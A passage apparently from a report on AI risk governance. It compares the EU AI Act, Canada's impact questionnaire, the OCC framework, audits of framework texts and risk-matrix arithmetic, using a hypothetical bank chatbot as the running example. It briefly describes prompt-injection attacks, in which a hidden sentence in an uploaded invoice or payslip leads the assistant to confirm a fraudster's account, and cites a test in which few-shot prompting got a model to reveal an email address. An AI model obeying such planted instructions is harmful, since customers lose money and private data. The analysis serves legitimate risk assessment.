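Article 9 sets out how the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks. For the overdraft version of the assistant, the bank would first identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. One such risk is that the assistant refuses creditworthy customers more often in some neighbourhoods than in others. The bank would then estimate and evaluate these risks for the intended use and for foreseeable misuse, such as customers uploading altered payslips. After launch, it would add any risks it found in its monitoring data.

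The bank must then choose measures in much the same order as ISO/IEC's ranking. Design changes come first, as far as is technically feasible, and information and training for users come last. The bank must judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. It must continue these steps throughout the system's life, and may combine them with the risk procedures that other EU laws already require. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information, so it does not cover everything that can go wrong in the work around a system.

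Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before launch against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance. This is stricter than NIST's voluntary Measure 2.5, because the bank cannot wait for the results before deciding what is good enough. But like many of the Act's requirements, this one mostly concerns process, and the bank still chooses the thresholds. It could accept an assistant that wrongly refuses 1% of eligible customers, or 5%. At 5%, it might have more trouble defending the remaining risk as acceptable, but Article 9 contains no figure that an authority could cite against it.

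Under the original law, these duties would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the following dates.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions in Article 5 |
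| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | The new prohibitions, and machine-readable marking by generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products under Annex I |

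In the recitals to the amendment, the EU's legislators attribute the heavy burden on companies to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and objects that the EU has only postponed what she sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems. As a result of the amendment, a bank can run a credit-scoring system until December 2027 without following Article 9, although banking, consumer and data protection laws still apply.

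The missing standards matter because they are supposed to supply the technical detail. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk systems. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard to appear was EN 18286, which covers providers' quality management systems (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The others were still in development then.

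The risk management standard, prEN 18228, would be the most useful one for Article 9, but it is still a draft. CEN's national members received it for comment in May, as shown on the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The German consultation ended on 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue entry from DIN, the German standards institute. The draft describes a process for identifying hazards, evaluating and controlling risks, and checking whether the controls work. Unlike ISO 31000, it deals with risks to people and expressly excludes risks to organisations.

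According to DIN's summary, however, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. The bank's limit of 20 wrong statements about fees a month would be an objective criterion, and so would a limit of 2,000. The people who draft these standards therefore have considerable influence over what the law means in practice. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho calls for more openness about their work.

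### Points in Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal departments calculate a risk level for systems that make or support administrative decisions, including one that sorts visa applications. They must complete an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when design begins and again before the system goes into production, and they must publish the final result. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Riskier answers score more points.

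The tool does not apply to private banks, and it doesn't suit the basic assistant well because answering a question about fees is not a decision about the customer. But the government lets anyone reuse it under an open licence, so the bank could try it on the version that decides on overdrafts. The table's last column gives invented scores for that version.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Overdraft version |
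|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 11 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 27 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **90** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 | 56 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | **62** |

The raw impact score is 90 of 169 points, or 53.3%. Level I runs from 0 to 25%, Level II from 26 to 50%, Level III from 51 to 75% and Level IV from 76 to 100%, so the raw score falls in Level III. However, a project that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points gets a 15% deduction from its raw score. The bank has 62 of 77 points, or 80.5%, which is just enough:

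90 × 0.85 = 76.5

76.5 / 169 = 45.3%

The overdraft version ends up in Level II, "moderate impact". With one fewer mitigation point, the bank would have 79.2%, receive no deduction and remain in Level III, "high impact". The deduction lowers a system by at most one level, and only if its raw score is not far above a boundary. For example, a raw score of 60% becomes 51% and stays in Level III.

The level determines, among other things, what kind of peer review the department must arrange and how much people must be involved in decisions. At every level, the department must get legal advice, test and monitor the system, and give people a way to challenge decisions. Carrying out the measures a level requires does not lower the level. To change it, the department must complete a new assessment with updated information about the project.

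The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how few requirements can apply at the lowest risk level. It describes a system that helps officials manage their work on benefit claims. Under an earlier version of the questionnaire, the system had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, received no deduction, and was rated Level I. That level did not require the department to get a peer review or notify the people affected.

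A system looks safer in this scheme when the department knows less about it, because the instructions require the lowest-scoring option for any question the department cannot answer. Suppose the bank's score for the algorithm falls from 9 to 2 because its supplier will not explain how the model works. The raw score drops to 83 points, or 49.1%, and the overdraft version falls to Level II without any deduction for mitigation. The second assessment might correct this if the department has learned more by then, but a buyer may never get the missing answers from its supplier.

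The questionnaire can also be criticized for covering in detail what a system could do to people but including little about why the system would do it. The nine questions about the algorithm cover matters such as whether it can explain its outputs, whether it continues to learn in use, and how it uses protected characteristics. They account for 15 of the 169 points, about 9%, compared with 52 points from 20 questions in the impact area. A system with the worst possible answers to all nine and no other points would remain in Level I.

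The assistant might refuse an overdraft to a customer who can afford one because it read an outdated salary, learned to copy the habits of overcautious loan officers, or followed an instruction hidden in an uploaded payslip. The consequences for the customer are the same in each case, so most of the impact answers are too. The data area relates more closely to the causes because it includes measures to ensure accuracy and reduce bias. The project area includes the risk that somebody exploits the system, but a team can acknowledge that risk without knowing how an attack would work.

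In the tool's defence, its score mainly decides how much further scrutiny a system receives, and a good peer reviewer can investigate the causes. But only systems that score high enough get a peer reviewer.

### Consequence, agency and oversight at the OCC

OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced the framework for bank examiners on 4 November. US agencies must now use the term "super intelligence" for AI. It covers ordinary fraud detection models as well as the most capable language models, and does not imply superhuman abilities.

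In the framework, the OCC suggests that banks may classify a use of AI by what a failure could lead to, how closely people oversee the system, and the "transfer of agency" (roughly, how much the bank lets the system decide or do on its own). The OCC contrasts these factors with how technically advanced the system is. In its example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can initiate transactions could present a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps employees draft internal documents. As the stakes rise, a bank might restrict the system's autonomy, have people oversee it more directly, and arrange more independent validation.

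Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, including whether a decision can be reversed, how sensitive the data are, which permissions the system has and how well the bank can explain the results. It also summarises the framework's distinction between a human in the loop, who approves each output before use, and a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene in practice. With 200,000 replies a month, the bank could realistically offer only the second kind of oversight for its assistant.

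The basic assistant would probably rank fairly low at an American bank, because most errors about fees cost little and the bank can refund them. Its access to transactions and the lack of review before replies go out raise its risk. If it could edit lists of payees, it should rank much higher, since a fraudulent payment can be large and hard to recover. The framework's risk tiers are illustrative, so an examiner would have to judge the case on these factors.

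| Version of the assistant | EU AI Act | Canada's questionnaire, if the bank borrowed it | OCC framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about accounts, cards and fees | Transparency duties only | Poor fit, as it makes no decision | Probably fairly low |
| Can also edit lists of payees | Transparency duties only | Still a poor fit | Much higher |
| Decides on overdrafts | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 | Level II with the deduction, Level III without it | Higher, as it affects access to credit |

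The OCC's framework does not bind banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with the framework, and that examiners should not treat AI as a separate risk category. If an AI system quoted the wrong fee, the error would count as an operational or compliance risk, as it would if an employee had made it. The advantage is that AI risks reach the people who already handle such errors. But a bank that records a planted instruction and a typing mistake under the same heading may not notice how different they are.

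The OCC's framework for examiners also fills part of a gap in the guidance on model risk. From 2011, American banks checked models such as credit scores using joint guidance from the OCC and the Federal Reserve, known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, replaced it. The new guidance, announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), covers statistical models and AI, except generative and agentic AI, which it excludes as "novel and rapidly evolving". The framework applies mainly to these excluded systems.

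If the overdraft version consisted of a language model that talks to the customer and a separate statistical model that calculates a credit score, the guidance on model risk would cover the statistical model and the examiners' framework would cover the language model. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that banks should still govern tools the guidance excludes through their general risk management. For models within its scope, the new guidance bases materiality on a model's purpose and on its exposure, meaning how much its output matters to the bank's decisions. It no longer calls for a review of every model at least once a year, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow it.

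Even in this looser form, the guidance calls for validators to check a model's conceptual soundness, which the other classification schemes largely do not. Validators have to consider whether the model's design and assumptions make sense for its intended use, and therefore why it might be wrong. But the agencies excluded the models whose failures are least familiar to banks. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the November framework, some principles of model risk management may be instructive for generative AI too, but the bank has to work out which ones.

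### The argument for ranking by consequence

Ranking systems by consequence makes sense because the damage an error does depends largely on what people and other software do with the output. A wrong account number in an internal draft may take an employee a few minutes to fix, while the same number in a payment order can make a customer lose the whole payment. A bank can assess the possible damage by following the output through its own procedures, without knowing how the supplier trained the model. The ranking also lasts longer than a technical diagnosis, because a supplier may replace its model several times a year, and each version may fail differently, while the bank still uses the output for payment orders.

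Ranking systems by the consequences of failure is also sensible when nobody knows how likely each system is to fail. A team with 40 AI systems and two people to test them can assume that every system will fail, compare the losses, and start with the systems whose failure could do the most harm. Ranking by technical sophistication would be worse, as the OCC's example of the simple agent shows.

But a team cannot derive the likelihood of a failure from its consequences. The assistant's wrong replies about fees expose 30 customers a month to a loss of 30 euros each, or 900 euros in total. If a successful attack on the version that can edit payees costs 3,000 euros, it is a hundred times as serious as one wrong fee by consequence alone. Two successful attacks a month would cost 6,000 euros, far more than the fee errors, but one a year would average 250 euros a month, less than the fee errors.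 To tell which rate is more realistic, the team has to know how prompt injection works and which outside documents the assistant reads. The bank might reasonably prioritize the rare large loss anyway, but it should do so knowingly.

The choice of controls depends even more on the cause. A high risk level often leads to a requirement for human approval, but a reviewer can meet that requirement without catching the error. If an employee has to approve each new payee, the control works when she calls the supplier named on the invoice at a number the bank already holds. It does little if she only reads the assistant's summary of the invoice, because the hidden sentence may have shaped the summary too. An employee who checks fees against the out-of-date tariff store will also approve the wrong figure.

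A risk level can hide differences between the systems assigned to it. Markets and regulators once treated all AAA-rated securities as low risk, whether they were solid corporate bonds or slices of complicated mortgage products, because their default risks seemed similar (Systemic Risk Centre, 2025). A governance team can make the same mistake by assuming that two AI systems at the same risk level need the same treatment.

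A team can only partly rank consequences without understanding failures, because it has to imagine a failure before it can estimate the loss. Someone who expects the basic assistant to get fees wrong will put the typical loss at 30 euros. Someone familiar with prompt injection will also consider a customer uploading a forged invoice with a hidden sentence that makes the assistant confirm the fraudster's account number, and will put the loss at the full amount of the invoice. This can happen even if the assistant can't edit payees, since the customer makes the payment. Under the EU AI Act, this assistant would be subject only to transparency duties. Article 9, which might have led the team to look for the hidden sentence, would not apply.

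## What audits of the frameworks' texts found

If the bank lets its assistant decide on overdrafts, Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act will apply to the assistant from December 2027. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) read these seven articles clause by clause to see how many of the requirements name the ways such a system fails.

### Requirements in the EU AI Act

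The researchers, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, first listed the requirements in the legal text. They started with the smallest numbered units, such as Article 9(5)(a), and split any unit that contained several obligations, using the words "shall", "must" and "may" as markers. This gave them 111 candidates. They dropped four from Article 8, which only says that providers must meet the articles that follow, along with seven permissions, six statements about bodies such as the European Commission, and seven phrases that only introduce a list. That left 87 requirements.

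Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research then sorted the 87 requirements into three groups. AI-specific requirements directly address a source of risk peculiar to AI, such as incomplete training data. Process requirements oblige the provider to set up or run a procedure. Documentation requirements call for a particular record or disclosure, such as the provider's contact details in the instructions for use. Raters could add a second label, and the final vote gave more weight to more confident raters.

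| Article | Requirements | AI-specific source of risk | Process | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10, data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11, technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12, record-keeping | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13, information for users of the system | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14, human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
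| **Total** | **87** | **27** | **40** | **20** |

Thirty-one percent of the requirements address an AI-specific source of risk, but none of those are in Article 9, which covers risk management. A bank reading Article 9 would learn how to organise its search for risks, but not which risks to look for.

The other articles help more. Two of the researchers used the raters' notes to compile a list of 40 risk sources that the seven articles address at least implicitly. The list includes over-reliance, as "automation bias". The instruction hidden in a payslip would fit under "adversarial input", and an invented salary figure under "insufficient accuracy", although that label doesn't explain why a model invents figures. Schnitzer and colleagues find that the requirements do not explicitly address changes in data distribution, such as those that follow a product launch, or emergent behaviour, which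 nobody designed into the system. They also say that explainability is omitted, but this is doubtful because their own list has an entry for output that "lacks interpretability". The list has no entry for a bank that rewards its assistant for the wrong thing.

How firm is the figure of 27? The raters' agreement was weakest on exactly this group. The usual measure is kappa, which compares the observed agreement (p_o) with the agreement expected by chance (p_e):

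κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The raters reached 0.73 for documentation, 0.66 for process and 0.61 for AI-specific risk, where one pair had only 0.46. As a rough illustration, two raters who each put a random 31% of the requirements in the AI-specific group would agree on 57% of all requirements. With that baseline, a kappa of 0.61 corresponds to agreement on about 83%, or disagreement on about 15 of the 87 requirements. The pair with 0.46 would disagree on about 20.

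The raters had also practised on 21 of the same 87 requirements, revising their instructions until agreement reached 0.61, so the final agreement figures may be slightly too high. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that all four raters came from one institution, so their agreement shows consistency but doesn't prove that they read the law correctly. At least one rater saw an AI-specific risk in 44 of the requirements. Counting all of these raises the share from 31% to 51%, which is no longer "a minority", but about half the text would still cover procedures and paperwork. The result for Article 9 looks more reliable, since its requirements closely resemble those in general risk standards.

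Schnitzer and colleagues regard this as a deliberate choice by the legislators. Article 9 leaves providers to identify the risks of their own system, so the sources named in the other articles are only a minimum. Their account of the law's design is convincing, because EU product law commonly leaves technical detail to standards. But most of those standards are still missing, and a provider such as a bank is responsible for foreseeing risks like prompt injection even if it has never heard of them.

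### Security concerns in three voluntary frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives a harsher assessment of three voluntary texts: NIST's framework, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, a checklist for trustworthy AI from an EU expert group. Five researchers reviewed the texts line by line and recorded a "concern" wherever following a recommendation or policy as written could weaken an organisation's security, for example by exposing sensitive data. They found 136 concerns.

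| Cause of the concern | NIST framework | ICO toolkit | ALTAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-defined process | 32 | 9 | 19 |
| Ambiguous specification | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| Data vulnerability | 16 | 11 | 4 |
| Unenforceable control | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **78** | **30** | **28** |
| Share "unaddressed", as published | 69.23% | 80% | 75% |
| Share rated high or extremely high, from the published counts | 63% | 63% | 61% |

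(One table in the paper swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI; its text and its other table agree on the figures above.)

The percentage of "unaddressed" concerns is the number the auditors rated high or extremely high, divided by all the concerns they found in that framework's text. The word "unaddressed" wrongly suggests that they took an independent list of threats and found most of them missing from the frameworks. Finding more minor concerns in a framework would lower its percentage and make it look better, even though its text hadn't changed. With 20 more minor concerns, NIST's share would fall from 69% to 55%.

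The percentages also vary within the paper. Its breakdown by risk level gives the lower shares in the last row, and its discussion section puts NIST at 56.41%. Different cut-offs for "high" may explain some of the variation. Even so, a governance team shouldn't quote 69% as the proportion of AI security risks that NIST overlooks.

Nobody wrote these three texts as security standards. NIST covers risk in general, the ICO toolkit covers data protection, and ALTAI covers ethics and trustworthiness. The paper accepts this and says that the frameworks have not failed at their original missions. It objects that organisations use them as security guides anyway and assume that compliance protects them. Organisations plausibly do make this mistake, but the audit did not measure how many. The paper's real-world examples also do not establish that vague frameworks cause breaches. One of them, the theft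 of data from the insurer Anthem in 2015, happened years before any of the three texts existed.

The audit is better evidence that the frameworks are vague than that they omit attacks, so the table's upper rows are more useful than the percentages. Under-defined processes and ambiguous specifications account for 93 of the 136 concerns, or 68%. For instance, the auditors object that NIST leaves "acceptable limits" undefined and asks for regular tracking without saying how often. The bank's team would have found a similar gap under Measure 2.5, where it had to supply its own error rate and sample size.

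Whether vagueness does any harm depends on who is reading. Four industry experts checked a subset of the concerns, mainly the serious ones, spending about 65 minutes each on average. The researchers dropped nine concerns about NIST's framework because the experts thought AI and cybersecurity specialists could handle the controls safely as written. This is hardly reassuring for a governance team of lawyers and compliance officers, because an instruction to evaluate security may be clear only to someone who already knows how to attack a language model.

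### How many risks the texts mention

The results of an audit that looks for faults depend heavily on what the auditors consider a fault. Another approach is to count how many risks from a common list each text mentions. The best-known list is the AI Risk Repository, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and their partners assembled from existing classifications. The first version, announced in 2024, drew on 43 frameworks and sorted more than 700 risks into 23 subdomains. The average framework mentioned 34% of the subdomains, and the broadest mentioned 70%.

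By March 2026, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) had grown to 1,725 risks from 74 documents, grouped into 24 subdomains. The average document still covers a third of the subdomains (eight, with a range from one to 20), so the newer lists have added to the literature without making the typical list broader. Only 7% of the documents cover risks from several AI systems interacting.

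The bank can infer little from these averages about the frameworks it would actually follow. Slattery and colleagues collected classifications of risk and excluded documents about how to assess it, whereas a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 is mostly about procedure. The count also gives every subdomain equal weight, though the bank's team needs its list to cover false information far more than the welfare of AI systems. In the 2024 version, only 44% of frameworks covered misinformation and 41% covered human-computer interaction, the domain that includes over-reliance.

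The same heading can also refer to different risks. Slattery and colleagues note that "privacy" may refer to a model that leaks its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Their own subdomains, such as "false or misleading information", also group risks with different causes. The repository also classifies risks by cause, but it records only whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The bank couldn't learn from this that it needed to update its tariff store. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not have two people independently extract and code every risk, and have not tested whether outsiders would classify risks the same way.

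Researchers at MIT and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have applied the same subdomains to laws, standards and other official texts. In the pilot, according to CSET, they compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had it classify over 950 documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that the mapping now covers more than 1,000. The subdomains mentioned in the most documents include security vulnerabilities, lack of robustness, privacy and transparency. Those mentioned in the fewest include the welfare of AI systems, interactions between several systems, and the economic and cultural devaluation of human work.

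Most of the documents in the mapping are American, and many are proposals that never became law. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the language model tends to report coverage wherever a text uses governance vocabulary. The model was particularly poor at interpreting "governance failure", which appeared to be one of the most covered risks, so the Initiative's *AI Governance Map* withdraws that finding. A systematic validation of the other results is still under way.

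*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses this data to distinguish documents that mention a risk in passing from those that treat it properly. It analyses 684 enacted and proposed US federal documents. A document has "good coverage" of a risk if it describes specific measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more. The table gives its counts for the subdomains closest to the bank's five failure modes.

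| Failure at the bank | Closest subdomain | Documents that mention it | With good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | False or misleading information | 91 | 25 (27%) |
| Decline on changed data | Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 (27%) |
| Prompt injection | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 73 (22%) |
| Specification gaming | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals | 38 | 10 (26%) |
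| Over-reliance | Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 (29%) |

Nearly half the documents mention AI security, but only about one in nine describes in any detail what to do about it. The researchers found nine mentions of interactions between several AI systems, and one document that covered them well. A document can cover "security" well without mentioning hidden instructions, because the subdomain also includes stolen data and faulty hardware.

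Hung and colleagues also compared the documents with the views of 272 experts. For 17 of the 24 subdomains, the experts' median rating of finance and insurance was "extremely vulnerable", yet only 93 of the 684 documents mention the sector. Hung and colleagues say that the counts measure attention and do not show that any sector lacks adequate rules. The archive generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without being about AI, and banking has many such laws. The sample also ends in January 2026, before the OCC published its new guidance on model risk and its framework for examiners.

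A count like this misses some failures because they begin outside the systems the team has assessed. For example, a call centre employee at the bank might paste a customer's complaint into a public chatbot to draft a reply. The team would not have assessed the chatbot, because nobody submitted it for approval. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026) call this shadow AI in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*. They compared five frameworks, including NIST's and ISO/IEC 42001, with ten causes of failure in government bodies, and rated each framework's coverage of each cause as full, partial or none. They rated all five "none" for shadow AI and for alert fatigue, in which security staff get so many false alarms that they miss real ones.

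The gap is believable, but the ratings are judgements made without formal coding, and some are questionable. The researchers credit NIST's framework with an "Explain" function that it does not have. In the text, they list the lack of a unit responsible for employees' AI use among the unaddressed causes, but in their table they mark it as partly addressed by all five frameworks. Even the rating for shadow AI seems severe in NIST's case. Govern calls for an inventory of AI systems, and a bank that took this seriously would ask its staff which tools they use. By the study's definition, general guidance that needs a lot of adaptation should count as partial coverage.

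### Crosswalks between frameworks

AI risk frameworks repeat one another in different words. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) describes the frameworks for reducing AI risk as fragmented, with inconsistent terms and gaps in coverage. To deal with this overlap, organisations that follow several frameworks usually use a crosswalk, a table that matches the clauses of one framework to those of another. NIST offers one between its own subcategories and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001.

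Measure 2.4, on monitoring a system in production, clearly matches parts of the ISO standard. The crosswalk pairs it with clause 9.1, on monitoring, measurement, analysis and evaluation, and with two annex entries, one on operating and monitoring the system and the other on recording event logs. If the bank has already written a monitoring procedure for its ISO auditor, it can sensibly use the same document for Measure 2.4.

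If the bank's procedure is to store every reply and review a monthly chart of response times, the document could satisfy both clauses. The assistant could still misquote the overdraft fee for months, because no one compares its replies with the tariff. The match between the clauses shows that NIST and ISO ask for similar things. It isn't evidence that either request, or the bank's way of meeting it, catches wrong fees.

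Other matches are much looser. For Measure 2.7, on evaluating security and resilience, the crosswalk points to entries on development data, roles and responsibilities, other organisational policies, impact assessment, objectives for responsible development and use, and design documentation. None of these entries has "security" in its title. A team that used them to collect evidence could fill the row for Measure 2.7 without ever testing the system by planting an instruction in an invoice. The team would also need to check the references against the published standard, because the crosswalk uses a draft and labels entry B.2.2 "AI policy" in some rows and "Customers" in another.

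Many companies record their compliance on platforms that link similar questions from different frameworks, which can turn a loose match into a larger problem. In *The Amplifier Effect*, Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) inspected the code of two such platforms, built in EU-funded projects for small firms, and found that both automatically copy an answer and its evidence to every linked question. In their example, a company answers "yes" when asked whether its risk assessment covers known vulnerabilities, and attaches a scan report. The platform copies both to three other questions, including one on whether the company's products reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. If the scan covered only one of three components, all four answers are unreliable.

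They estimate the number of claims that rest on one answer as:

A ≈ 1 + k × (F − 1)

F is the number of frameworks in use, and k is the average number of linked questions in each additional framework. With F = 4 and k = 3, one answer supports ten claims. Kekatos and colleagues call this an upper bound, and they studied how the platforms work, not how people use them. Their examples come from cybersecurity and data protection law, but a platform that linked AI frameworks in the same way would carry the same risk. They recommend requiring users to confirm some copied answers individually, such as those that would overwrite an earlier answer. Users would then save less time, and companies buy these platforms to save time.

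A unified taxonomy links every framework to one central list of risks, so the frameworks don't have to be matched with each other individually. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) presents such a list from Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems. The list has 70 entries and links to 18 external frameworks. Its entry for leaks of personal data corresponds to entries in seven of them. Four of these matches are exact, two are close, and the match with the EU AI Act is narrow because the relevant clause concerns attacks on confidentiality.

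The same paper uses published test results for GPT-4-0314, an OpenAI model from 2023, to show why the seven matches establish nothing about a particular model. Testers placed an email address in the model's context and tried to get the model to reveal it. It did so in 0% of trials when they simply asked, 51% after they showed it one example of such a disclosure, and 84% after three examples. A supplier could match its privacy control to all seven frameworks and report any of these figures. Eticas grades by the worst result, which gives this model an E, the lowest grade. The firm has a commercial interest in the argument, since it sells audits and keeps most of its test methods private, but the test figures come from a public benchmark.

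### What reading a text cannot show

Reading a framework closely can show that it omits a failure or leaves a term undefined, but not what an organisation does with the text. One bank could respond to Measure 2.5 with a rigorous test and another with a token one, and an auditor of the text would give both the same finding. Even a detailed clause about prompt injection protects nobody if the person filling in the form copies last year's answer. The audit of the 136 concerns assumed that organisations implement each framework flawlessly, so it does not cover either case.

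The number of texts that mention a risk also doesn't indicate how often the failure occurs. Legislators may write about security because attacks are common, because cybersecurity law gives them wording to borrow, or because other legislators have done so. Slattery and colleagues did not record the likelihood or severity of their 1,725 risks, so if the bank used the repository as a checklist, it would have no basis for choosing which entry to start with.

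Two teams might also interpret the same clause differently. Schnitzer and colleagues' raters had similar backgrounds and only had to classify requirements by type, yet they disagreed on some. The bank's lawyer, product manager and security officer have less in common, and they have to judge how likely a forged invoice is to fool the assistant and how much harm it would do.

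## What a likelihood and severity score can mean

The bank's lawyer, product manager and security officer will probably turn their judgements about the forged invoice into a score. The usual tool is a risk matrix, a grid that combines ratings of likelihood and severity. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) lists it among the most common techniques for deciding which risks need treatment. Suppose the bank uses the matrix below, with losses in dollars, and multiplies the two ratings to get each score.

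| Likelihood within a year | Under $10,000 (1) | $10,000 to $100,000 (2) | $100,000 to $1 million (3) | $1 million to $10 million (4) | Over $10 million (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1–10% (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 10–50% (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 50–90% (4) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Over 90% (5) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |

### The arithmetic of a risk matrix

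A 9% chance of losing $9 million rates 2 for likelihood and 4 for severity, so it scores 8. An 85% chance of losing $150,000 rates 4 and 3, so it scores 12. A bank that treats the highest scores first would start with the possible loss of $150,000. The expected losses, which are the probabilities multiplied by the amounts, point the other way:

0.09 × $9,000,000 = $810,000

0.85 × $150,000 = $127,500

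The risk with the lower score has more than six times the expected loss. Risk aversion doesn't justify the ranking, because a bank that fears large losses would worry even more about the $9 million.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) traces such errors to the use of ordinal ratings. Like school grades, these ratings put things in order but don't measure the distances between them, so multiplying them has no defined meaning. In the example, $9 million is 60 times $150,000, but the severity rating rises only from 3 to 4. A probability of 85% is about nine times one of 9%, and the likelihood rating doubles. The matrix therefore gives far more weight to the difference in likelihood than to the difference in severity.

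Adding the ratings would work better if each step on both scales were a tenfold increase, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. With likelihood bands of under 1%, 1–10% and over 10%, both risks would total 6, a tie that is still wrong but less misleading.

The bands are also so wide that the cell containing the $9 million risk gives the same score of 8 to expected losses from $10,000 to $1 million. If someone revises the probability of that risk from 9% to 11%, its score rises to 12.

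Other risk matrices have these problems too. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analyzed matrices mathematically and found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Krisper repeats one of Cox's examples, which uses a matrix from an American military standard. A leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour, which adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, gets a medium rating, while a leak of ten pounds once a week gets a high one.

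Cox also set out conditions for a usable matrix, the weakest of which is that every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom category. The bank's matrix fails this condition if scores of 12 and above are red and scores of 5 and below are green. A 0.9% chance of losing $9 million is then green, with an expected loss of $81,000, while a 55% chance of losing $110,000 is red, with an expected loss of $60,500.

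The ranking can be at its worst when the more likely risks are less severe. Cox shows that a matrix can then be "worse than useless", because it leads to worse decisions than choosing at random. The blog Eight to Late (2009) says this pattern is quite common in practice. The bank's risks follow it too, since wrong fees are frequent but cost little, while fraudulent payments are rare but expensive.

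### Why people still use matrices

Koessler and Schuett, writing for companies that aim to build AI with human-level abilities across most tasks, "strongly recommend" risk matrices. They argue that a matrix is easy to use, lets managers compare very different risks, and gives executives and auditors a picture they can understand. These advantages matter to a governance team that has to put fraud, complaints and legal claims on one page.

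One limit they describe is that the rating depends on how finely a team divides its risks. If the bank lists "attack on the assistant" with a 15% chance of a $2 million loss, the entry scores 12 and is rated red. If it lists hidden instructions, stolen logins and tampering with the tariff store separately, each with a 5% chance of the same loss, each entry scores 8 and none is red, even though the assistant is the same. Koessler and Schuett recommend describing all risks at a similar level of detail, and suggest that a company could give severity more weight than likelihood when it sets priorities.

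Some experimental evidence counts against the claim that matrices communicate well. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, in which matrices were not always better than text for presenting risks. When a matrix's scales rose in uneven steps, labels that reflected this helped people understand it.

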